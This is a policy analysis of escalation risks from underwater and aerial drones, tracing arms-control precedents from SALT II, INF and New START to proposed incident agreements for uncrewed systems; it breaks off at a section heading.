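The feared sequence begins when a country detects a foreign drone near its missile submarines and concludes that its rival is preparing to destroy them. It responds by sending more submarines to sea, attacking the drone or raising its nuclear alert. The rival then mistakes these precautions for preparations to launch. Each step could follow from the one before, but none is certain to.

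A drone can cause alarm only if it is detected. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in, so a foreign drone would rarely come near one. China and Russia keep theirs closer to home in "bastions", which they can protect with ships, aircraft, mines and fixed sensors. An American drone in a bastion would be closer to the submarines and more likely to be detected, so inadvertent escalation seems most likely to start there.

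**Finding the submarine.** Suppose one submarine is moving at random in an area of 1 million square kilometres. A drone travelling at 9 kilometres an hour, and able to hear the submarine up to 5 kilometres away on either side, covers 90 square kilometres an hour. If *R* is the area it covers per hour and *A* the whole area, its chance of passing within range in *t* hours is roughly

1 − e^(−*Rt*/*A*).

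Small drones could come within range of a submarine if there were enough of them. Over 30 days, one drone has a 6 per cent chance of doing so, and a fleet of twenty has a 73 per cent chance.

Recognising a submarine is harder. If each of the twenty drones tests its recordings once a minute, and one test in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the fleet will give about 86 false alarms in those 30 days. A less sensitive test would give fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Stefanick says a real search can involve thousands or millions of such tests every hour.

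A nuclear submarine can outrun a glider, which covers about 1 kilometre an hour, or an Orca, which covers about 15. The 40-metre Chinese craft can reportedly reach 37 kilometres an hour, but travelling fast makes noise and uses up energy. A drone following a submarine also has to report what it finds. Stefanick points out that if a tracking tag were attached to a submarine, a signal strong enough to reach the hunters could also reach the submarine's defenders. A drone that reported by sound would have the same problem, and one that surfaced to use radio would risk losing contact with the submarine.

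Experts disagree about how long these limits will last. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) warns that widespread sensing could one day make American missile submarines vulnerable, and City St George's suggests the oceans could become far more transparent by the 2030s. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that, of the technologies in this debate, only artificial intelligence applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

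Software may improve, but it cannot recover a sound too faint to reach the sensor, and submarines are getting quieter. Stefanick also expects the new technology to help defenders more, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in a rival's waters. Even so, he considers passive sonar on very quiet submarines or underwater drones perhaps the most important near-term sensor threat inside the bastions.

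Drones can find missile submarines most easily near harbours, because a drone waiting outside a port does not have to search an ocean. C4ISRNET's *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026) reports that missile submarines are vulnerable in port and while travelling on the surface. It cites Ukraine's claim that an underwater drone damaged a Russian submarine at Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, in 2025. Russia keeps its missile submarines in the Arctic and the Pacific, but the claim gives their commanders more reason to worry about a small drone near the harbour entrance.

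A government may fear a drone more than the drone's abilities justify. China could point to a 2018 statement by the American commander in the Pacific, quoted by Stefanick, that China's armed missile submarines represent a capability "that must be countered". In the 1980s the US Navy openly planned to threaten Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. American forces might enter a Chinese bastion only to hunt attack submarines, but China could not easily tell that its missile submarines were not the target. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting some anti-submarine operations for this reason, even if that reduced its conventional advantages.

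The easiest response to an underwater drone is to attack or seize it. China's seizure of an underwater glider in 2016 led to protests but not to a military alert. Sending more submarines to sea would be more dangerous, because a rival would probably detect their departure by satellite and could misread it. A submarine already at sea may do better to stay slow and quiet to avoid the same risk.

A government with few submarines at sea has more reason to panic if a rival might be tracking them, unless it also has land-based missiles that could survive an attack. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of tracking each submarine independently, it has a 25 per cent chance of tracking both submarines in a force of two, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of tracking all ten in a force of ten.

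**Misreading the response.** The nuclear alarms of 1960, 1962 and 1973 suggest that one side's alert can prompt the other's, but there is no public record of an underwater drone setting off this whole sequence. In peacetime, a government that finds a drone has time to ask questions and little reason to expect a nuclear attack. The sequence is more plausible in a conventional war that has already sunk attack submarines and damaged naval bases. Missile submarines rarely transmit, so their government could not quickly check that they were safe and might see a drone found among them as part of a campaign to destroy them.

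### Whether a drone is a ship

Governments have little legal guidance for judging how serious an attack on an underwater drone would be. Liliansa (2025) points out in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship but not a ship. Under Article 29, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks of its nationality, be under a commissioned officer's command and have a crew under military discipline.

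Kraska and Pedrozo argued in 2016 that the glider was not a warship, because it had no crew, but that it was still a government vessel with sovereign immunity, so no other country had jurisdiction over it. The US Navy's legal handbook, however, allows a warship's commander and crew to work remotely. *From technology to law* argues instead that Article 29 requires a warship to have people aboard, and that uncrewed craft able to use force are closer to weapons such as naval mines.

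A coastal state's legal options against an underwater drone depend on whether the drone is a warship, another kind of ship, or not a ship. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* explains that the state may ask a warship to leave its territorial sea, but may take "necessary steps" against other ships that break the rules of passage. According to Liliansa, a drone that is not a ship has no right of passage. It might still have immunity as state property, but that too is unsettled. Baird Maritime's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* raises the question of legal status for gliders, which can drift on ocean currents, and notes that Indonesian fishers have caught some believed to be Chinese.

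Two governments can therefore attach very different importance to the same act. In 2016 the United States said China had seized a sovereign vessel, while China said it had picked up an unidentified object. If Washington had followed Kraska and Pedrozo's advice, it would at least have made its threshold clear, as RAND recommends, but it would also have found it harder to avoid responding to a second seizure.

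### Why markers fail under water

China could tell from the glider's markings who owned it, but not how the Navy would use its data. The markings were readable only because the glider was at the surface. Seawater absorbs and scatters light, so even a bright painted sign is invisible from tens of metres away. The radio signals that ships use to broadcast their identity lose most of their strength within a few centimetres of water. Very low frequency signals reach deeper, but need transmitters too large for a drone to carry.

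Article 20 of the convention avoids this problem in the territorial sea by requiring submarines and other underwater vehicles to surface and show their flag. It does not apply further out, where the United States and China had their dispute. CNAS has proposed standard signals for uncrewed vessels, but signals that work on the surface would have to be replaced with sound when a vessel is underwater.

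A drone could carry a sound beacon to signal that it is harmless. The beacon would be little burden on a temperature survey, but it would ruin an attempt to follow a submarine secretly, because the submarine would hear the drone coming. In signalling theory, this difference makes the signal more credible. But an attacker could switch the beacon off at the last moment, or send a noisy drone to distract attention from a silent one. Navies also often want to keep their surveys secret, because the route shows where they expect their submarines to operate, so many harmless drones would probably stay silent too.

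## Visible differences between drones and cruise missiles in the SALT II treaty

In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, the treaty from their second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It included rules for telling unarmed drones from cruise missiles and tankers from bombers. The rules tried to make use of visible differences, which are easier to see on aircraft than on vehicles under water. The most demanding rules required differences in what the aircraft could do, which are harder to fake than a sign or a radio code.

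### Why negotiators could not count cruise missiles

A cruise missile is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead to a target and does not come back. According to *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980), the American Tomahawk was about 6.2 metres long and 53 centimetres wide, small enough to fit in a submarine's torpedo tube. It flew below 60 metres at about 850 kilometres an hour and corrected its course by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

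Earlier arms control had relied on satellite photographs of large objects such as missile silos. A Tomahawk cruise missile was easy to hide, and even a good photograph of one would not have shown its range. A conventional warhead of useful size takes up much of the room that a light nuclear warhead leaves for fuel. The US Navy wanted a conventional version that could hit ships about 740 kilometres away, while the Defense Department and many NATO countries wanted a nuclear version with a range of about 3,700 kilometres. Huisken thought the two might look identical. Watching test flights would not have revealed a missile's full range, because the owner can end a test long before the fuel runs out.

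The warhead was hidden inside the missile, and one ship could carry both versions. An observer who did not know the range or the warhead could not tell whether a missile was meant to sink ships or destroy Soviet cities.

In January 1976 the United States proposed range limits of 300 miles for missiles launched from land, 1,200 miles for those launched from the sea and 1,500 miles for those launched from aircraft. Huisken pointed out that nobody could have verified these limits, since all three kinds might have looked the same even up close.

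### A Tomahawk with a camera

Replacing the warhead with a camera would turn a cruise missile into a reconnaissance drone, and somebody could later put the warhead back. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed this possibility in Geneva on 22 December 1978. Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that the Soviets wanted the treaty to cover unarmed versions of missiles that normally carried weapons, such as a reconnaissance Tomahawk. They did not ask to treat every pilotless aircraft as a cruise missile. The two sides' chief negotiators were to look for a "type rule" to settle the issue.

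The next day, Gromyko went further and asked to count all unarmed cruise missiles, perhaps with an exemption for an agreed number, according to *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978). He also complained that the Americans had not told him how many they used for "peaceful purposes". President Jimmy Carter wrote on his copy of the message that the Soviets did not seem to want an agreement.

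Huisken, who had to rely largely on press reports, wrote that the United States accepted Gromyko's demand. He presumed that Gromyko feared long-range American drones that were supposedly for reconnaissance or target practice but that crews could quickly fit with warheads. But the text that Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the following June exempted unarmed drones that looked different from cruise missiles, which was closer to what the Soviets had asked for on 22 December.

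### The rules on unarmed drones

Paragraph 8 of Article II defines cruise missiles as "unmanned, self-propelled, guided, weapon-delivery vehicles" that rely on aerodynamic lift for most of their flight. The paragraph mainly covers missiles launched from aircraft. A separate protocol, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, applied the same definition to missiles launched from land or sea, but only until the end of 1981.

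The rules about drones are in the agreed statements and common understandings attached to the paragraph, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979). The main one, the type rule, counted every vehicle of a type as a weapon-delivery vehicle, whatever it was carrying, if either side had tested or deployed one vehicle of that type to deliver weapons. Similarly, one test flight of more than 600 kilometres put every cruise missile of that type in the long-range class.

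The type rule spared each side from inspecting individual machines, and it gave the owner a selfish reason to make armed drones look different from unarmed ones. Suppose a treaty allowed a country 500 armed long-range drones, and the country had 400 surveillance drones of one type. Arming a single one would make all 400 count toward the limit. If the country instead built 50 armed drones that looked different, only those 50 would count. An owner usually lacks this incentive when it flies a cheap drone past a nervous neighbour.

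SALT II did not count "unarmed, pilotless, guided vehicles" as cruise missiles if the other side could tell them apart from cruise missiles by "externally observable design features", but an owner's promise that a drone carried only a camera was not enough.

SALT II barred both sides from converting unarmed drones into cruise missiles with a range of over 600 kilometres. It also barred the reverse, probably because cruise missiles refitted with cameras would have been easy to rearm.

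Both sides declared that they had no plans to test or deploy air-launched unarmed drones with a range of more than 600 kilometres while the treaty lasted. If either side's plans changed, it had to notify the other well in advance. Target drones, which gunners and pilots shoot at for practice, were exempt from this notification but not from the type rule or the ban on conversion. The exemption was still generous, given that the American Firebee began as a target drone, became a reconnaissance drone over Vietnam and China, and fired a guided missile in a 1971 test.

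### Tankers, patrol aircraft and bombers

Crewed aircraft raised a similar problem. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, which NATO called Bisons, to refuel other aircraft in flight, but the same type also served as a heavy bomber. The treaty counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job.

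A functionally related observable difference has to affect what the aircraft can do. White paint would make a tanker easy to recognise but would not stop it from dropping bombs. Permanently closing its bomb bay would be better, if the other side could see the change. The treaty required the differences to be verifiable by "national technical means", which are satellites and other remote sensors. The aircraft's owner could make this easier, for example by parking it in the open.

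The Soviet Union had to modify all 31 tankers to have such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the text did not specify the modifications. In Jervis's terms, the negotiators wanted an index (evidence that is hard to fake), not just a signal.

The two sides treated the Tupolev-142 much more leniently. Although this submarine-hunting aircraft was closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, they agreed that in its current form it was a different type and needed no visible modification. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union to improve the Tupolev-142 for hunting submarines and stated that this set no precedent for other aircraft. The caution was sensible, because the Soviet Union later based a new cruise-missile bomber, the Tupolev-95MS, on the Tupolev-142's airframe.

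Existing heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those that did not, but that difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force put rounded fairings where the wings met the fuselage on the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles. The fairings served more as a marker, since a B-52G could have carried the missiles without them. This weaker standard was tolerable because a B-52G without fairings still counted as a heavy bomber, so secretly arming one with cruise missiles would have gained less than disguising a bomber as a tanker.

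The Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile, seemed to share parts with the shorter-range SS-20. Deployments of the two would have been very hard to tell apart, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the United States sought and obtained a ban on the SS-16 instead of relying on visible differences.

### What took effect without ratification

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering SALT II. The treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period for modifying the tankers never began.

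Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's terms as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan continued this policy in 1982, although he later accused the Soviet Union of violations. He abandoned the policy in May 1986. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* (Reagan, 1986), he called the treaty flawed and pointed out that it would have expired by then even if the two countries had ratified it.

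In November 1986 the United States deployed its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding the treaty's combined limit on such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles. *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that the aircraft flew to its base in Texas with no cruise missiles aboard, only the external fittings and internal equipment for launching them. The bomber counted toward the limit because it was equipped to launch cruise missiles, and satellites could photograph the external fittings.

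The Pentagon considered the bomber deployed only when it reached the base, but under Article VI a converted bomber counted once it left the workshop, which this one had done days earlier. A few days hardly matter when two countries are comparing the size of their arsenals, but an air-defence crew would want to know what an aircraft was carrying that morning.

So the rules for bombers had some practical effect, at least on the American side, but only as a political commitment. The drone rules had less occasion to apply, because neither side had planned to deploy the long-range air-launched drones that worried Gromyko. The years of restraint are therefore poor evidence of how well the rules would have handled such drones.

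### The INF Treaty and armed drones

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, so inspectors did not have to determine which kind of warhead a missile carried. The treaty also kept SALT II's rule that if one missile had been tested or deployed to deliver weapons, all missiles of that type counted as weapon-delivery vehicles. Its definition of a cruise missile closely resembled the one in SALT II.

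That definition became awkward when the United States put missiles on its Predator drones. Before the first test firing in 2001, American officials had to decide whether an armed Predator would violate the INF Treaty, and they concluded that it would not.

Russia later argued that armed American drones such as the Predator and the Reaper were banned ground-launched cruise missiles. It had a reasonable case on the wording, since a Reaper is unmanned, propels itself, stays up by aerodynamic lift, delivers weapons and has a range of well over 500 kilometres. The United States replied that the treaty covered missiles, which fly one way, and not aircraft that return to base and fly again.

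The American reading seems better. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly from launch to impact before running out of fuel, which does not suit an aircraft designed to land. Its rules on launchers also make little sense for a drone that takes off from a runway. Russia also had a tactical reason to raise the matter, since the United States was accusing it of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. The negotiators could have prevented the argument by specifying whether the vehicle had to be expendable.

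Loitering munitions make it harder to distinguish drones from missiles by whether they return. Some smaller ones can land by parachute if they find no target, so the same munition can behave like a reconnaissance drone on one flight and a missile on the next. Russia's larger Geran-2 takes off from a ground launcher, can fly more than 1,000 kilometres and destroys itself in the attack, so it would almost certainly have counted as a missile banned by the INF Treaty, even on the American reading. The treaty ended in August 2019, before Russia began building the Geran-2.

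### From photographs to inspections

The START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from the 1990s onwards, allowed each side to inspect the other's weapons up close. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides also held exhibitions to show each other the differences between versions of their bombers and air-launched cruise missiles.

Senior US Navy officers argued that limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles were unverifiable because nobody could tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones or be sure that a navy would not secretly convert one type to the other. *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* (Myers, 1989) examined inspections, tags, seals and detectors for nuclear material, and concluded that technology was no barrier to verification. Myers thought the Navy should have argued instead that it needed the missiles.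 The US and Soviet governments settled for political declarations outside START I, in which each promised to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles.

Under New START, which entered into force in 2011, inspectors could check details that satellites could not see. To make the B-1B bomber unable to carry nuclear weapons, the US Air Force welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for cruise-missile pylons and removed cable connectors from the weapon bays. Russian inspectors could see that the connectors were missing.

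Even with inspections, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had made some B-52H bombers and submarine launch tubes incapable of nuclear use. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, ending the two countries' duty to show each other such differences.

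### A present-day drone under the 1979 rules

SALT II might not have covered the Reaper, because the Reaper takes off from a runway, and the treaty and its protocol covered cruise missiles launched from aircraft or from land- and sea-based launchers. But it is still worth considering how the rules would apply to the Reaper if they covered all drones.

| SALT II rule | Effect on a Reaper | What would defeat the rule |
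|---|---|---|
| One armed vehicle makes the whole type count | Every Reaper counts as armed | Arming a type without a visible test |
| Unarmed drones are exempt if they look different | A version that visibly cannot carry weapons is exempt | Explosives inside a camera bay |
| One flight of over 600 km makes the whole type long-range | Every Reaper counts as long-range | Extra fuel inside a drone tested only over short distances |
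| No conversion between unarmed drones and long-range cruise missiles | No arming of the exempt version | Changing the payload between flights |
| Advance notice of long-range air-launched drones | Notice of a new programme | Nothing, but the notice does not explain any particular flight |

The type rule is easy to apply to the Reaper, but it would do little to protect an unarmed one. US Customs and Border Protection flies unarmed versions, which would count as armed unless they looked different from the Air Force's. A foreign radar crew might already assume that any Reaper is armed, and the rule would reinforce that assumption. Some Russian Gerbera drones carry explosives, so every foam decoy of the same design would also count as a weapon. The rule would help most with a type of drone that no country had ever armed, because the owner could not fly even one of them armed without making the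 whole type count as armed.

The Tu-141, a Soviet reconnaissance drone that can fly about 1,000 kilometres, has since been converted in the way that the ban was meant to prevent, and its original appearance would have given no warning of this. In March 2022, one crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, Croatia. Croatian officials said that it had carried a bomb, but it was never clear who had launched it. That December, Russia said that Ukraine had attacked two of its bomber bases with Soviet-made jet drones, which analysts widely took to be converted Tu-141s.

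#### Speed

Speed looks like a promising observable difference, because radar can measure it at a distance. The United States already uses it in export controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missile technology, applies its strictest rules to systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whatever their purpose. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) explained why the United States was relaxing its approach to drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, which is just under the Tomahawk's cruising speed.

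Speed distinguishes a Reaper from a Tomahawk, but the Geran-2, which is also a weapon, flies at less than a quarter of the Tomahawk's speed. Observers can therefore use speed to rule out a fast cruise missile, but not to conclude that a drone is harmless.

#### Internal payloads

A functionally related observable difference works best when the weapon needs a large, visible external feature. Even a Reaper is not ideal, because its missiles hang under the wings, which hide them from satellites overhead. Observation satellites in 1979 could make out details 15 to 30 centimetres across, according to the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). A Hellfire missile is about 18 centimetres in diameter, so it would have been hard to make out even if the wings had not hidden it.

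Newer combat drones, such as China's GJ-11, carry weapons in internal bays. An armed drone and an unarmed one look the same when the doors are closed. The owner could weld the doors shut, but an outsider would need to inspect the weld, as Russian inspectors did with the B-1B. A drone with a large camera bay is a harder case, because the bay has an innocent use, so the owner will not want to seal it.

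Cargo aircraft can be armed without modification. In December 2021 an American MC-130J transport dropped a pallet from its rear door over the Gulf of Mexico, and the pallet released a cruise missile that hit a target. SALT II restricted such tests by barring long-range cruise missiles from aircraft other than bombers, with an exception for up to sixteen test aircraft. But once a country has developed the pallet, any suitable transport can carry it, and an uncrewed one could too.

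How long a visible difference remains useful depends on how quickly the owner can undo it. Turning a tanker back into a bomber might take weeks in a workshop, long enough that satellites have a fair chance of detecting it. Changing a drone's payload may take an hour, so a day-old photograph is very little evidence of what the drone now carries, though it can still be some evidence that the tanker has not been converted.

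#### Software

A change in software would be even harder to see. An update might let a surveillance drone recognise a radar and dive into it, using the same camera, engine and wings as before. The type rule would still cover the drone in principle, since one test as a weapon would reclassify the whole type, but someone would have to notice the test.

The Mershon Center's paper shows why this matters. It argued that a new weapon had to pass through development, testing, production and deployment, and that the United States had a chance of detecting each stage. Even if that chance were only 50 per cent, the probability of all four escaping detection would be

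0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06.

The calculation assumes that the chances of detection at each stage are independent, which is optimistic, because a government that hides one stage well will probably hide the others too. A software update to drones already in service needs no new factory or visible deployment. If one test flight is the only stage that outsiders could detect, the chance of escaping detection rises to 50 per cent. If the developers test the update only in simulation, outsiders have nothing to detect.

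SALT II partly addressed this problem for missile tests by barring each side from encrypting the data a missile radioed back if encryption would impede verification. A similar rule for drones would require the owner to leave some test data readable, but it could not cover simulations run inside a laboratory. Inspectors might compare a drone's code with an agreed copy, as they once compared bombers with an agreed description. But the owner could load different code within minutes of their leaving, and the drone would look the same.

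## Markings, signals and rules of conduct proposed for uncrewed systems

SALT II regulated what drones and cruise missiles looked like. Most current proposals would instead regulate how uncrewed craft behave near another country's forces and what they broadcast. Much of their content comes from agreements that navies made for crewed ships and aircraft.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the late 1960s, Soviet and American warships sometimes bumped each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes over ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union took more than two years to accept. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972.

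The Federation of American Scientists lists the main commitments in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships must keep out of the other navy's formations. Crews must not stage mock attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Ships manoeuvring near each other must use standard international signals, and ships must give warning when submarines are exercising nearby. The agreement allows spying, but *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) quotes its rule that surveillance ships must "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision".

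The two navies gave up a set of actions that look like the start of an attack, but captains do not have to reveal what their ships are for. A captain who saw a gun swing towards his ship therefore had better evidence of hostility than before 1972. The distance rule also gave him time, which the earlier calculations suggested is often more useful than a marker.

The agreement faced a hard test in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when an American landing ship, USS Harlan County, went to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the United States alleged six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets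 might call the postponement a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The American delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish outings.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was building up the fleet to confront the Soviet Union and had little reason to flatter it, so his testimony deserves some weight. Better relations in the 1970s, however, may have contributed to the decline.

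The harassment never stopped entirely. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. Reviews continued after the Cold War. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) announced one, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports another in May 2021. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records similar agreements that eleven other NATO members signed with the Soviet Union.

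The main weakness for drones is that the 1972 text defines aircraft as "manned" military aircraft only. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine commander, points out that the Russian fighters' conduct before the 2023 Black Sea collision would have broken the agreement if the American drone had had a crew. He doubts that wider coverage would have prevented the collision, since a state can choose to ignore a rule. Coverage would at least have given the Americans a specific violation to raise at the next review. Russian officials suggested in 2016 and 2017 that they were open to updating the agreement, and a U.S. Naval Institute article argued that Washington might be overlooking this.

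### The 2014 code and the US–China memorandum

Pacific navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao, China, in April 2014, by an overwhelming majority according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet. China and the United States both take part, but compliance is voluntary.

Under the code, whose English text appears with a Japanese translation in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), ships call each other on a common radio channel, in English unless they agree otherwise. A crew that doesn't know whom it is calling addresses an "unknown station" and adds details such as the station's position, course and speed. This may not be enough, since the American warnings to Iran Air 655 also gave a course and speed, and its pilots may not have realised the warnings were meant for them. Captains can tell each other how they intend to manoeuvre, which is the closest the code comes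 to covering purpose, but they don't have to.

Its definition of naval aircraft includes uncrewed ones, but its definition of naval ships covers warships, auxiliaries and submarines without mentioning uncrewed vessels. Shugart reads it as not counting uncrewed vessels as warships. They might still qualify as auxiliaries, because that definition requires military ownership or control and does not mention a crew. An auxiliary must also be a "vessel", however, and lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is one, as Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains.

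Even where the code covers drones, much of it is written as if people were aboard. It discourages captains from shining lights into cockpits, which would have little effect on a Reaper because its crew is elsewhere. The rule on interference with command and control systems, which the code calls a possible safety hazard, is more relevant to a Reaper. It advises a crew that detects interference to identify the source and ask for it to stop. That would be reasonable advice for accidental radio interference, but it is useless against deliberate jamming.

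The United States and China signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014 and added rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015. Shugart finds that the 2014 definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders are not to shine lasers at people, but it contains no rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its data link. The 2015 rules for avoiding collisions are ambiguous when one aircraft has no pilot.

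The memorandum also says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. Two years later, China seized the American glider off Subic Bay. Whether this broke the memorandum depends on whether its definition of a military vessel covers uncrewed craft.

### An agreement for autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 paper for CNAS. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet other countries' forces, mainly in the air and at sea. Governments would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, consult about incidents and perhaps keep an emergency hotline. The agreement would have to be in writing so that everyone knew what to expect, but it could be legally non-binding.

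The proposed rules are modeled on maritime prize law as well as the 1972 agreement. Prize law began in the twelfth century and regulated how ships treated each other in wartime. A captain at sea could not ask his government for instructions, so states agreed in advance on which ships he could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how he had to treat a captured crew. An autonomous system without a radio link cannot ask for instructions either. Outsiders can observe whether it follows the rules even though they cannot read its code.

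Horowitz and Scharre want self-enforcing rules, meaning that a side that broke them would hurt itself. An army that kills prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. The usual rules for avoiding collisions work this way too. When two ships meet head-on, both turn right, and neither gains by turning left.

Rules about purpose are much harder to make self-enforcing, because an attacker gains by looking harmless. Prize law broke down for a similar reason. Submarines in the First World War could obey it only by surfacing, where they were exposed to attack and lost the surprise that made them useful, and Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. A small attack drone that had to announce itself would also lose its advantage.

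The paper also considers what a country could do alone, such as declaring that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will defend themselves if someone shoots at them. If every country did this, and every machine complied and recognised attacks correctly, no machine would start a fight. But in 1983 a Soviet pilot fired more than 200 cannon rounds near an airliner as a warning, and an autonomous ship might respond to a similar burst by firing back. The promise also means little for a loitering munition, which has nothing to fire except itself.

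Another suggestion is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The pilot's signal is believable because the other pilot can see the missiles, but an observer can't see a system's software to check that its marking is accurate. The marking would also show how autonomous a system is, not its purpose, and an autonomous aircraft could be mapping the seabed while a remotely controlled one could be about to bomb a port.

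Even a truthful autonomy marker might mislead. Many systems switch between modes, and Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, causing accidents. They warn that a signal that people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as having no signal, or more so.

Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, makes a related case for an agreement but focuses more on what happens after an accident. The agreement would give governments a procedure to follow when an autonomous system causes harm, so they would not have to improvise one while angry. This seems more attainable than making a system's purpose visible in advance, because both governments may want to avoid escalation once something has gone wrong.

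### Shugart's proposals

Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS turns these ideas into a negotiating plan for the United States and China. Washington would begin by declaring that it will apply the existing agreements to its own uncrewed craft, preferably together with allies. It would then ask China for small amendments that cover uncrewed craft explicitly. More ambitious measures would follow:

- Uncrewed craft would have standard signals and, where feasible, working radio frequencies for talking to crewed ships and aircraft.
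- Neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors or interfere with its control links.
- The owner would tell others when a craft was no longer under effective control.
- Either side could announce areas in which it would operate only unarmed uncrewed craft.
- Neither side would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.

The signal for loss of control has good precedents. Under CUES, a ship whose steering or engines fail sounds at least six short blasts and shows two black balls by day or two red lights at night. In American airspace, a drone that has lost its data link can send the transponder code 7400. A foreign radar crew that saw a Reaper turn unexpectedly and received that code would have an innocent explanation for the turn.

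An attacker could send the same code. Suppose that in a crisis half the drones entering a closed area are attacking, and that 80 per cent of the others have lost control and send the signal. Suppose that shooting down a drone that is not attacking is a tenth as bad as letting an attack through. By the earlier formula for markers, the signal protects the stray drones only if fewer than 8 per cent of attackers copy it.

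An automatic distress signal could be more useful to the governments dealing with the incident afterwards. India took two days to acknowledge publicly that it had accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. Pakistan might have doubted an automatic signal too, but a signal sent before impact is harder to dismiss as an excuse invented later.

#### Closed areas

Proposals for closed areas differ in which craft they would exclude, and this affects how easily outsiders could check compliance. Horowitz and Scharre would keep autonomous systems out of some places, but an outsider cannot tell whether a drone is autonomous. Shugart would keep out armed ones, which outsiders can identify only when the weapons are visible. A ban on all uncrewed craft would be the easiest to check, since an observer would need only a craft's position and some evidence that it had no crew. But both sides would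 lose the most surveillance under such a ban, and it would disadvantage the United States, which watches China's coast from much further from home.

A minimum distance would have fewer drawbacks. If drones had to stay 37 kilometres (20 nautical miles) from foreign warships, a Reaper-like aircraft that turned towards a ship at 300 kilometres an hour would take a little over seven minutes to reach it. A slow loitering munition would take about twelve minutes at 180 kilometres an hour, and a cruise missile less than three at 850. The rule would give crews time to judge slow drones but do little about fast weapons.

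Horowitz and Scharre expect any such map to be hard to agree on, because the most dangerous places are usually those whose ownership is disputed. A government may fear that keeping its drones out of an area will look like giving up its claim. Shugart therefore doubts that the two countries would accept permanent areas and suggests that they announce temporary ones when tension rises.

#### What outsiders can check

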